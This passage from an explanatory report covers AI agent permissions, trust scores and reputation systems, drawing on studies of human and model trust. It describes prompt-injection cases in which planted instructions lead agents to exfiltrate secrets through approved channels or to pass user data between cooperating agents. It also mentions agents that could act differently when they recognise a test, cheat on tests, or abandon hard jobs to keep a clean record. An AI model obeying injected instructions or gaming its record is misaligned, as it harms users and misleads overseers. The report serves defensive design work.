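An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Singh and Srinivasa showed this with a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. The attack planted an instruction for the agent to send a file of secrets to the same service.

When Singh and Srinivasa cut off the agent's network access, no attack caused harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another because it could no longer upload anything. They then let a separate program deliver requests to approved destinations. The agent could send its reports again, but secrets also got through. They note that approving a destination does not mean approving the data sent there.

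Checking the contents helped somewhat. A filter that blocked any complete line from the secret file let all the ordinary work through, but two attacks evaded it by sending a password without its label. In a further test, a rule that accepted only one exact form of report blocked both attacks, but also blocked both legitimate reports with slightly different formatting. A more flexible version accepted those reports and still blocked the attacks. These small experiments with one model show that an approved channel can carry unapproved information, but they provide little evidence of how common such failures are.

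The invoice token has the same weakness. It ensures that the money goes to the supplier, but not that the company owes it. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four separately designed systems, CaMeL among them, left nearly the same few cases unsolved, including one in which a document legitimately tells the agent what to pay. If the user wants the agent to do what the document says, tracking the source of the data can't reveal that the document is forged.

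Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An office assistant may reasonably have permission to read customer records or to send email, but an agent with both permissions can email the records to a stranger. Odersky and colleagues note that rules applied to one step at a time don't catch this. Similarly, 150 invoice tokens of £1,840 each add up to more than the company has in its account, so the company needs to limit the total as well as the value of each token.

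Combining agents creates a similar gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three cooperating agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An instruction hidden in the applicant database did not affect the agent that read the database or the agent that coordinated the work. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

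Their solution is to send trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected individually and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. The gain over individual protection was tiny on these attacks, but the guarantee, which had failed between agents, now holds for the whole group, and that matters more.

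### Who writes the policies and who approves the exceptions

Least authority depends on someone knowing what each task requires. This is easy for an invoice but harder for a request like "sort out our problem with the supplier", because the agent may need to read old emails, offer a discount or cancel an order, and nobody knows which until it has started. A tight policy will therefore block some useful steps, and loosening it brings back much of the original risk.

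The CaMeL paper concedes, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain its policies. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through. Benchmark results don't show all of this work, since CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo were specific to that benchmark. A company that has a model write the policies instead needs to know how reliable the model is at that task, which is another domain with its own failure rate.

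Many systems ask a person to decide uncertain cases. This works if the questions are rare, but when an agent asks for approval dozens of times a day, people start to click "yes" without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a design that reduces the number of questions by letting the agent take the policies into account when it plans. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this design completed 73.2 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 75.7 per cent for an earlier design called FIDES, but needed about half as much human intervention. A company might well accept the slightly lower completion rate, because a person who answers half as many questions can give each one more thought.

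### Advice and intent

Capability tokens can't limit the harm caused by bad advice. Suppose a company asks an agent which of two suppliers is more likely to go bankrupt. The agent needs permission only to read some accounts and write an answer, which is almost harmless by the standard of least authority, but if the answer is wrong, or favours one supplier for a hidden reason, the company may sign a £200,000 contract with the wrong firm. The manager who signs it uses her own authority, so she becomes the confused deputy. The company therefore has to judge the advice by checking it, or by the agent's record of giving similar advice.

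Tokens can't verify intent either. The company can mark a token "for invoice 4417", and the bank can refuse it for any other invoice, but the bank can't tell whether the agent is paying because the company owes the money or because paying is the quickest way to clear the queue. Hu and Rong therefore call constraint "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it". Its great advantage is that it works even when nobody knows the agent's goals. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies the same idea when testing its limits on delegation. It inserts the harmful action directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model, so the result depends mainly on the limits and very little on how well the model resists.

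Tight limits also make an agent's record less informative. If an agent's tokens only let it pay the right supplier the right sum, it will have a perfect record of not stealing, whether or not it would steal if it could.

### Wider permissions for a better reputation

That drawback matters when a company uses the record to decide whether to relax the limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls this *graduated authority*. Agents with little trust get caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. The idea is sensible and resembles how companies treat new employees. It lets honest newcomers start and spares managers from closely supervising agents that have done the same job well for months.

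One way to set the cap is to limit the expected loss on each payment. After n clean payments, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n. If the company will accept an expected loss of at most L, then

cap = n × L / 3

If L is £5, 300 clean payments justify a cap of £500, and 12,000 justify a cap of £20,000. The formula doesn't account for an agent that defects when the stakes rise, but the company can reduce that risk by relaxing one limit at a time. Raising the cap for suppliers already on file exposes the company to much less theft than letting the agent add new payees.

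A global score would undo most of this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that an agent whose reputation exceeds a threshold could get standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work. Suppose a company sets the threshold at an overall success rate of 97 per cent and counts small payments as routine. Agent A from the earlier comparison then gets standing permission to make them, although it got 8 of its 20 payments wrong, while B, which is better at payments, doesn't qualify. This mistake is more expensive than a bad ranking, because the score now determines how much money A can move without anyone checking.

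To guard against the worst cases, the proposal would give agents in high-stakes fields access only when they need it and only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. It also discusses replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills. But reputation laundering can still get an agent past the threshold for routine work, and a company that makes thousands of small payments may lose more through these routine permissions than through the few large transfers it watches closely.

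*Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes a circuit breaker, which cancels an agent's tokens throughout a chain of delegation if the agent's score suddenly drops. A global score is better suited to this than to granting permissions, because pausing an agent's payments for a day does the company little harm. The main danger is that a rival could trigger the breaker with false complaints, so the company would want to check the evidence before making the pause permanent.

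## How people and AI delegators read trust information

Separate scores for payments, travel and summaries can improve a company's decisions only if the person choosing an agent doesn't combine them into one overall impression. A manager who sees 60 per cent for payments and 99 per cent for summaries might conclude that the agent is fairly good overall. Researchers studied this tendency long before AI agents existed, mostly by giving people several automated aids and making one unreliable.

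### One faulty aid among several

Someone with *component-specific trust* judges each part of a system by that part's own record, which is the highest degree of functional specificity. Under *system-wide trust*, they have one level of trust for the whole system, so a failure in one part lowers their trust in the rest.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave 36 people a simulated drone mission in which they had to follow a moving target while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was more reliable than the other, but participants combined their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system.

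Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges, with aids that were either 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' performance, but their rates of agreement with each aid showed that their trust was still largely system-wide. This is discouraging for separate trust scores, which also inform people about each part of a system.

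Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) tested automated aids for eight gauges in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was 70 per cent reliable and the other seven were perfect. Participants depended less on the perfect aids too, whether the faulty aid gave false alarms or missed real failures. False alarms reduced participants' willingness to act on a warning, and to take silence as a sign that all was well, more than misses did.

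System-wide trust also makes people trust the faulty aid too much. Someone who rated all eight aids at their average reliability, 96 per cent, would underrate the perfect ones by only 4 points but overrate the faulty one by 26.

Some earlier experiments had the opposite result. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, one of three subsystems sometimes failed, and operators could lose trust in it without losing trust in the other two. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews both groups of studies and suggests two reasons for the difference. Lee and Moray's operators worked with the plant over several days, while most later participants had about an hour. Many later studies also imposed time limits or a second task, and busy participants may feel they have to rely on everything. If these explanations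 are right, a manager who spends a week comparing agents should keep their scores apart better than a supervisor who has to approve dozens of their actions an hour.

### Giving each component a voice

Making the parts of a system look different doesn't seem to be enough to get people to trust each part separately. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment with four drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes, in which participants still based their trust on the system as a whole. The researchers therefore tried giving the parts different voices.

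In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had four, each with its own name and voice. For the first 12 rounds, the automation worked perfectly in every room. For the next 48, it failed 40 per cent of the time in the living room and never in the others. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100:

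| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average of the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust in the other rooms also fell slightly, but the drop was not significant. With one voice, trust in those rooms rose, perhaps because they looked good by comparison. The experiment therefore didn't reproduce the spread of distrust seen in the gauge studies, so it can't show that separate voices prevent it.

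Lopez and colleagues count any influence of one room on another as system-wide trust. By that standard, four voices worked better. But students who heard one voice distinguished good automation from bad more sharply. They rated the perfect rooms 44 points above the living room, while students who heard four voices rated them 18 points above it. The true difference in reliability was 40 points. A company that wants its staff to notice which tasks an agent does badly might prefer one voice.

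Both groups used the automation less in the living room after it became unreliable. The number of voices had no significant effect on use, although average use in the other rooms rose from 34 to 51 per cent with one voice and stayed at about 35 per cent with four. A larger study might show whether that difference is real.

People also judge a human expert and an AI separately when the two work together. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan, in which a technician sometimes made a mistake that an AI helped to correct, and combined the results with those of 157 people from an earlier study of academic advising. The experts' mistakes lowered trust in the experts but, appropriately, hardly affected trust in the AI, which had not caused them. People seem less careful to distinguish one algorithm from another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief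 Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, cite a study in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

### Competence and intention in one robot

The gauge studies suggest that people would mentally average a set of trust scores. But when people judge several qualities of one machine, they seem to keep those judgments separate.

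Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked 400 people to decide whether to let a simulated drone choose its own destination or give up points to steer it themselves. Half thought another person was controlling the drone. The delegation results below come from the 200 who thought it was a robot.

Each drone was either skilled or unskilled, and either bold or cautious. A bold drone went where there were more targets, even in bad weather. "Intention" in this study means only appetite for risk, so the experiment can't show how people judge loyalty or deception.

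Participants watched the drone search for targets over five rounds and saw the results. They then decided whether to trust it with two new tasks, without seeing any results. Mapping needed the same skill as searching but involved no choice about risk. Fire-fighting needed a new skill but involved the same kind of choice about risk.

On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated the competence of skilled drones at 0.52 and of unskilled ones at 0.29. They rated the risk appetite of bold drones at 0.66 and of cautious ones at 0.42. To see how far these impressions carried over to the new tasks, Xie and colleagues measured how much each rating changed, so a smaller number means that more carried over:

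| | Searching to mapping | Searching to fire-fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Intention | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Impressions of the drone's competence carried over more to the task that needed the same skill, and impressions of its intention carried over more to the task with the same choice about risk. (The paper's sentence about intention reverses this, but its figures fit its prediction.) The differences are small, but a single level of trust in the drone would not produce this pattern.

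The model that best predicted whether participants would delegate was

log-odds of delegating = 1.36 + 0.94C − 1.80I + 2.46R − 2.35P + 3.99(P × I)

C is the drone's competence and I its appetite for risk, both as the participant rated them. R is the part of the participant's overall trust rating that C and I don't explain. P is 1 if the participant preferred the riskier option and 0 if not. (In the mapping task, P stands for a preference for accuracy instead.)

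Because of the last term, a drone's boldness makes some people more likely to delegate to it and others less likely. The coefficient of I is −1.80 for a cautious participant and −1.80 + 3.99 = 2.19 for a bold one. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of delegating to a cautious drone. If the drone is bold instead, which raises I by 0.24, the chance falls to 39 per cent for the cautious participant and rises to 63 per cent for the bold one. If the drone is skilled instead of unskilled, the chance rises from 50 to about 55 per cent for both.

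Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see how much worse it became. They compared the versions using AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra terms. A lower score is better, and a difference of more than 10 usually counts as strong evidence for the lower-scoring version.

| Model | AIC above best | BIC above best |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0 |
| Without the rest of overall trust (R) | 37.4 | 31.8 |
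| Without competence | 39.3 | 28.1 |
| Overall trust only | 82.0 | 59.6 |
| Without intention | 83.6 | 66.8 |

Overall trust (R) alone was a much worse predictor than the complete model, though removing R from the complete model made it worse too. Part of the gap comes from participants' own preferences, which the trust-only model also leaves out, rather than from their beliefs about the drone. Leaving out preferences is a problem for a single published trust score as well, because every reader sees the same number even though the same boldness should raise it for one reader and lower it for another.

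### Why both findings can hold

People in the gauge studies judged the reliability of several similar components, whereas people in the drone study judged two qualities of one agent. Tracking which of eight similar aids is faulty takes eight separate records, whereas seeing one drone as skilled but reckless takes only two impressions, of a kind people form of drivers and colleagues all the time. The same person could therefore average across components and still distinguish competence from intention.

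The experiments differed in other ways. Xie and colleagues asked about competence and risk separately after every round, which may have encouraged participants to think of them as distinct. Their participants also made one decision at a time, while Keller and Rice's had to watch two gauges and a moving target.

An agent's scores for competence and intent are like the drone's two qualities, while its scores for payments, travel and summaries are more like the gauges. If the comparison holds, readers would make better use of a separate intent score than of twenty domain scores. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments had to read a table of scores, and a hidden goal is much harder to judge than a willingness to take risks.

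### One language model, many tasks

Trusting a general-purpose AI model separately for each task is harder than doing so with a row of gauges, because the same name and chat window cover every task. Biswas and colleagues tested what happens to people's expectations when they switch tasks. In their experiment, 240 people each made a total of 30 decisions using one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy was different in each task.

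Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. If their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the grammar task with an estimate of 90 per cent instead of 60 would start the travel-planning task with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher. Participants also revised their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. If the results justified a drop from 80 to 60 per cent, they would go down to about 70.

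Carrying over a third of the difference is a form of pooling. It could be about right for tasks on which models' competence is correlated, although Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to reset their beliefs for each task. Slow learning is the bigger problem, because users then keep a wrong first guess through several failures.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how users' guesses about a model's abilities can make a better model less useful. In its example, two models can both do arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees that the first model can only do arithmetic will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be right. A user who decides that the second is good at mathematics may give it all three kinds of question. If there are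 equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. This is compatible with the carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found, because one answer about a television comedy is much weaker evidence than ten rounds of grammar checking. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained on the judgements predicted a revision 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

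They then used that program to compare people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models, all now obsolete. For users willing to rely on a model when they were 50 per cent sure of it, expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who required 99 per cent, expectations matched GPT-4 worst, at 0.379. But the best model at that level scored 0.392, so the claim that stronger models mislead cautious users more depends on differences of at most 0.013.

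Newer evidence suggests that people pay more attention to how many errors a model makes than to which tasks it gets wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, and would earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

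Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. There was no significant difference between bids after errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) and after errors on hard ones ($0.25; p = 0.161). The estimate is precise enough that a difference of 5 cents, the smallest Anthis and colleagues considered meaningful, is unlikely. However, errors on easy tasks lowered participants' expectations of AI on a questionnaire, and may have lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

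These averages don't show whether participants had learned the pattern. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average much the same. A tool that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is worth $0.45 per attempt, 20 cents more than one that succeeds half the time, but the bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may also have doubted their own skill.

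### Showing reliability for each task

If people don't work out an agent's strengths from experience, an interface could show them. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes one, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Software sorts requests into 30 types and calculates two figures for each:

win rate = comparisons a model won / comparisons it took part in

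tie rate = comparisons that ended in a tie / all comparisons

The interface would show the user how it had classified a request, let the user correct the classification, and then recommend the model with the highest win rate for that type of request. For types where ties were common, it would ask a clarifying question or have a second model check the answer. A high tie rate is an unreliable warning sign, though, because two models can also tie when both give excellent answers.

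Gu found that knowing the type of request improved predictions of which model would win. The request type is therefore useful information, but the test included no users, so it can't show whether people would act on that information.

An older experiment gives some reason for hope. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students radar images for one second each and asked them to look for a target. An aid gave its confidence that a target was there as 75, 50 or 25 per cent, and these figures were accurate. When the images were clear, students followed the figures closely, reporting a target 77, 52 and 34 per cent of the time.

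Half of the students had read that the aid was highly advanced, and the other half that it was obsolete. This general description had no significant effect when the images were clear, but it did when they were poor, even though the confidence figures were on the screen. When the aid was 50 per cent confident, students who believed it was advanced reported a target 66 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the others.

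Someone who can't read the language of a legal translation is in much the same position as the students with poor images. If a company shows its staff a high global score next to a mediocre score for translation, the global score might still influence them most where they are least able to check the work.

### What trust questionnaires measure

These studies are hard to compare because they measure trust differently. Geels and colleagues recorded how often people agreed with an aid, Lopez and colleagues asked one question about each room, and Anthis and colleagues measured bids.

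Even standard questionnaires don't measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues compared two common ones in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024), using data from earlier experiments. One (Jian and colleagues, 2000) measures trust and distrust as separate factors. The other (Chancey and colleagues, 2017) follows Lee and See's three bases of trust. Scores on the two were only weakly related. In the second questionnaire, the three bases (performance, process and purpose) were distinct factors, which is further evidence that people can distinguish different qualities of one system.

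People's stated trust is also a poor guide to their behavior. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that, on average, people who trusted automation more were only slightly more likely to depend on it. Xie and colleagues' participants reported more trust when they thought a person was controlling the drone, but were not significantly more likely to delegate. A company that wants to know whether separate scores help should therefore check which jobs its staff give to which agents. Staff saying in a survey that the scores are useful would be much weaker evidence.

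### AI models as delegators

AI agents also choose and check other agents. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that one agent's mistake can become another's input without a person seeing it. So it matters whether AI models use trust information any better than people do.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested six models in a game. Four players locked in a room need a four-part password, and each knows one part. A player can pay a coin to check another player's part. A player who announces a wrong password dies, but if nobody announces a password, a random player dies. Three of the players were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a simple program whose reliability Chen controlled. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked when it remembered earlier games than when it did not.

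When the fourth player was always right, four of the models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its checking only slightly, from 6.2 to 5.7 checks a game. Continuing to check didn't keep it alive, because almost all of its deaths came from waiting too long to announce a password.

The models differed more when the fourth player got one answer wrong in the first game and was reliable afterwards. The share of checks aimed at that player rose from 7 per cent without memory to 48 per cent with it for GPT-5.1, and from 3 to 28 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it stayed at about a quarter. Chen describes the two Claude models as checking the whole team again, which resembles the system-wide trust that people show.

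That may be too harsh, because players never see who gave a wrong answer and have to work it out, so checking everyone after one failure can be sensible. When the fourth player failed in two consecutive games, both Claude models directed more than half of their checks at that player, so they could single out a culprit once the evidence was clearer. Each condition had only ten runs, so smaller differences between the models mean little.

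Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested newer models on 324 scenarios with stated probabilities and costs, so the best choice can be calculated. In one scenario, a partner does a job in domain X, then one in domain Y, then a more important one in X. The partner has an independent 70 per cent chance of being good in each domain. A good partner succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 30 per cent.

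1. If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good in X rises to (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5 per cent.
2. A software update then has a 40 per cent chance of resetting the partner's ability in X to even odds. The chance that it is good falls to 0.6 × 87.5 + 0.4 × 50 = 72.5 per cent.
3. The last job therefore has a 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3 = 73.5 per cent chance of success. A failure costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.50, so it is better to delegate.

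The calculation doesn't include the result of the job in Y. A model that refused to delegate the last job because the partner had failed in Y would make the same mistake as the people watching the gauges.

To test for such mistakes, Chu and Huang gave seven models pairs of histories that differed in one respect. In five pairs, including one based on this scenario, the difference should not have changed the decision. Five models got all five pairs right, and the other two got four. But the rules in this scenario state that the two domains are independent. A company's records rarely include such a statement, so an agent would have to estimate how closely payments and travel are related.

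Across all the scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B. Many errors came from checking too much. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to pay for a test of the partner, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29, often when the result couldn't have changed its next decision.

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that the partner was good or poor, so the models didn't have to work them out. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its earlier mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four and made three. Qwen3.8 27B seemed to gain the most, with eight corrections and no new mistakes, but in six of those cases at least one of the two answers was invalid. The probabilities described only the partner, so the models still had to work out the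 losses from each choice.

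## What a multidimensional trust record must contain

A trust record is a file of separate entries about an agent, each covering one kind of task and one kind of evidence. A company can calculate a score from the file whenever it needs one, but it can't reconstruct the file from a score. Every field takes effort to fill in, so a field belongs in the record only if people would make a serious mistake without it. Agent B's entry for payments might look like this:

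| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Versions of the model, instructions and tools; list of permissions | Crediting one agent with another's work |
| Operator | A registered company | Welcoming back a cheat under a new name |
| Domain and difficulty | Invoices of £20 to £500 from suppliers on file | Treating small payments as practice for large transfers |
| Trials | 20 started, 19 correct | Trusting a high percentage from a handful of jobs |
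| Severity | One duplicate payment of £85, refunded | Counting a typing error and a lost transfer as equals |
| Check | An accountant compared each payment with the order | Taking a prompt reply as proof of good work |
| Issuer and payer | A customer, unpaid | Mistaking advertising for evidence |
| Dates | March to May 2026; expires after a year or a change of model | Relying on the work of an agent that has since changed |
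| Recognisable as a test? | Probably, because the accountant left comments | Assuming that conduct under observation will continue without it |
| Type of evidence | Performance | Inferring sound methods or honest goals from good results |

Process and purpose need their own entries. The process entry might be that B compared the bank details with the supplier file in 17 of the 20 payments, according to its logs. The purpose entry is "unknown" if nobody has run a propensity test on B.

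Every field must allow the value "unknown" because the usual substitutes are misleading. A zero makes an untested agent look bad, while leaving the item out of an average can make the agent look good, as happens with unchecked work in HCS-25. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study of the ERC-8004 agent registries, found 2,946 ratings with the tag "trade" and the value 0. No standard defines whether that 0 means a failed trade, no trade or something else. The record should also distinguish between no checks and 480 checks that found nothing.

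### Filling in the fields

An entry has to identify the whole agent, including its permissions. If B could pay only suppliers on file, its 20 payments are no evidence of what it would do when free to choose the recipient.

The number of trials should include every job the agent started. If the operator counts only finished jobs, an agent can keep a perfect record by abandoning any invoice that looks difficult.

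The record needs to state what each failure cost and, if known, what caused it. A sum of money is better than a label such as "minor", which means different things to a corner shop and a bank. The cause matters because, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out, an agent could unfairly lose its reputation by faithfully carrying out a malicious user's instructions. The paper proposes that audits separate such cases from the agent's own failures.

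The type of check can matter more than the result. *AgentReputation* ranks checks by how informative they are and how hard they are to fool. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, ranks below automated tests, and adversarial expert review ranks highest. In its example, ten security audits checked only by automated scanners count for less than thirty reviewed by experts. The ranking gives only the order of the checks, so it doesn't show how much less those ten audits should count.

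A real rating shows why this field is necessary. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) displays an ERC-8004 entry from 2 June that gives an agent a "successRate" of 95. According to the accompanying note, the reviewer looked at the agent's declared role, registration and metadata and confirmed that it was present and responsive, but the note mentions no completed job.

The issuer matters because developers, customers and rivals have different reasons to be generous or harsh. Fifty entries from one issuer are weaker evidence than fifty from independent issuers. A review that the developer paid for or could have vetoed may still be good evidence, but readers need to know about the arrangement.

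Whoever ran the trial should judge whether the agent could have recognised it as a test, because the agent's operator has an interest in the answer. Even an independent tester may not know, so the entry should often be "unknown".

### New names and false identities

Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are easy to get, cheaters can return as newcomers, so communities end up treating all newcomers badly. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, a specification for agent identities, has fields for a verified human sponsor and for a limit on a new agent's starting trust score. The limit reduces what an operator gains from each new name, but an operator with many names still gets a starting score for each one.

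Using many false identities at once is called a *Sybil attack*. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* reputation function can resist it. A symmetric function calculates reputation purely from the pattern of ratings and ignores who the participants are. A plain average of all ratings is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if nobody chooses trusted participants in advance. The proof works by copying the network:

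1. Suppose the ratings in a network give agent B the highest reputation.
2. A cheat creates one false identity for every participant, with agent X in B's place. The false identities then rate one another exactly as the real participants do.
3. The network now consists of two identical halves. A function that ignores names can't tell X from B, so it has to give them the same reputation.

X now shares first place without having done any work. Copying a whole network can be cheap. On Base, one of the blockchains that host ERC-8004, reviewers had left 122,798 ratings by mid-May 2026, at a median fee of $0.0027 per rating. Copying them all would cost about $330, plus the cost of setting up the identities.

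The solution is to give some participants a special status. A company could start from three customers it knows, and count other raters only to the extent that those customers have dealt with them. The false half of the network has no connection to these customers, so X gets no reputation from it. But an honest newcomer without connections gets none either. Two companies may also reach different results for the same agent, so there is no longer one global reputation. This method works only if each entry names its issuer in a form that readers can trace.

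### How much evidence survives an update

An agent can keep its name while the system behind it changes. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala et al., 2026) gives the example of a supplier whose agent passes a security audit and then quietly gets a new model. Its certificate stays valid, although nobody has audited the new version.

Courtney and colleagues propose tying each agent to an internet domain name. Any change to the agent's software or declared abilities requires a new version number, a new certificate, and an entry in a log that nobody can secretly alter. The log proves which version the operator declared and when, but not that the agent is running that version. They leave that problem for future work.

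Reputation can carry over from one version to the next under the same domain name, because each log entry links to the version it replaced. If a different operator takes over the domain, the registry must revoke the previous registration. An optional identifier for the legal entity can connect all of an operator's domains, which makes it harder to escape a bad record by switching to a new domain.

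The log preserves the old record but doesn't determine how much that record should count after a change. Erasing the record after every change would mean losing a history of 300 clean payments over a one-line code fix, while counting it in full would hide a serious decline for months.

Suppose an agent with a long, clean record gets a new model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the update has damaged its handling of payments. If a damaged version fails 30 per cent of the time, the expected failure rate rises by 3 points, however long the old record is. A short retest can remove most of this risk. If the agent then makes ten correct payments, and an undamaged version never fails, the probability of damage falls to

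0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

Subtler damage takes longer to rule out. If a damaged version fails only 3 per cent of the time, ten correct payments reduce the probability of damage to 7.6 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 80.

Which evidence remains valid should also depend on what changed. Rewording an email template probably doesn't affect the payments record. A new permission doesn't invalidate the evidence of competence, but the old record can't show how the agent will use that permission. After a change of model, evidence about purpose should expire first, because even closely related models can behave differently, as two versions of Gemini 4 did in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

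An operator may also undo an update. Under Agent Name Service, the operator registers the old code again as a new version and revokes the faulty one. Entries from before the update are then more relevant than the latest ones, so each entry should identify the code that was running as well as its version number.

### Comparing the proposals

Several proposals would store more than one score, but they differ in who can add evidence and in how much anyone has tested them.

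| Proposal | What it stores | Who can write to it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentReputation* | A card for each type of task | Verifiers using a stated method | No experiments |
| *TrustFlow* | A list of 384 numbers per agent | The system, from interactions and complaints | A test with 50 agents |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Signed credentials for particular skills | Other agents and certifying bodies | No experiments |
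| ERC-8004 | Numbers with free-text tags and optional files | Anyone except the agent's owner or operators | More than 155,000 public ratings |
| Agent Name Service | A log of versions, with trust scores from separate providers | Registries write the log; any provider can publish scores | A draft specification |

*AgentReputation* comes closest to the entry for B. Each piece of evidence includes the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. It has no separate field for how serious a failure would be, who paid for the check, or whether the agent could have recognised a test. The framework stores large files off the blockchain and their digital fingerprints on it, which makes tampering visible but doesn't show whether an entry was true in the first place.

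*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a portfolio of credentials. A company that needs a legal translator would search for agents with a legal translation credential from an issuer it trusts. Hu and Rong warn that credentials can outlast the good behaviour that earned them, and that people may rely on a certificate from one domain in another. A credential that reads only "certified for payments" omits the number of trials and the size of the payments, so it should link to the full entry.

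*TrustFlow* represents each agent's reputation as a vector in a space of topics. The vector's direction shows what the agent works on, and its length shows how much trust the agent has accumulated. The test ran ten search queries over 50 agents in eight fields. Without an attack, 78 per cent of the top five results came from the right field. This fell to 74 per cent when two medical agents promoted each other, but didn't fall under three other attacks, including reputation laundering.

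This evidence is encouraging but very limited. With ten queries and five results each, a fall of 4 points means two results out of 50 changed. A result also counted as correct if the agent worked in the right field, whether or not it was any good, so a company could get five payments agents without learning which of them make mistakes.

Agent Name Service separates three layers of evidence: identity, operational checks such as security audits, and behaviour such as completed transactions and disputes. A "Trust Index" provider turns this evidence into a signed evaluation, and competing providers can evaluate the same agent differently. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes an index that combines scores from all three layers. If an attack made an agent's success rate collapse, its behaviour score would drop at once, and customers could refuse to connect before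 anyone revoked its certificate.

The layers are useful only if readers can see them separately, because in a combined score, good paperwork could make up for poor work. The Linux Foundation has announced plans to launch Agent Name Service as an open project, so the details may change.

### ERC-8004 in use

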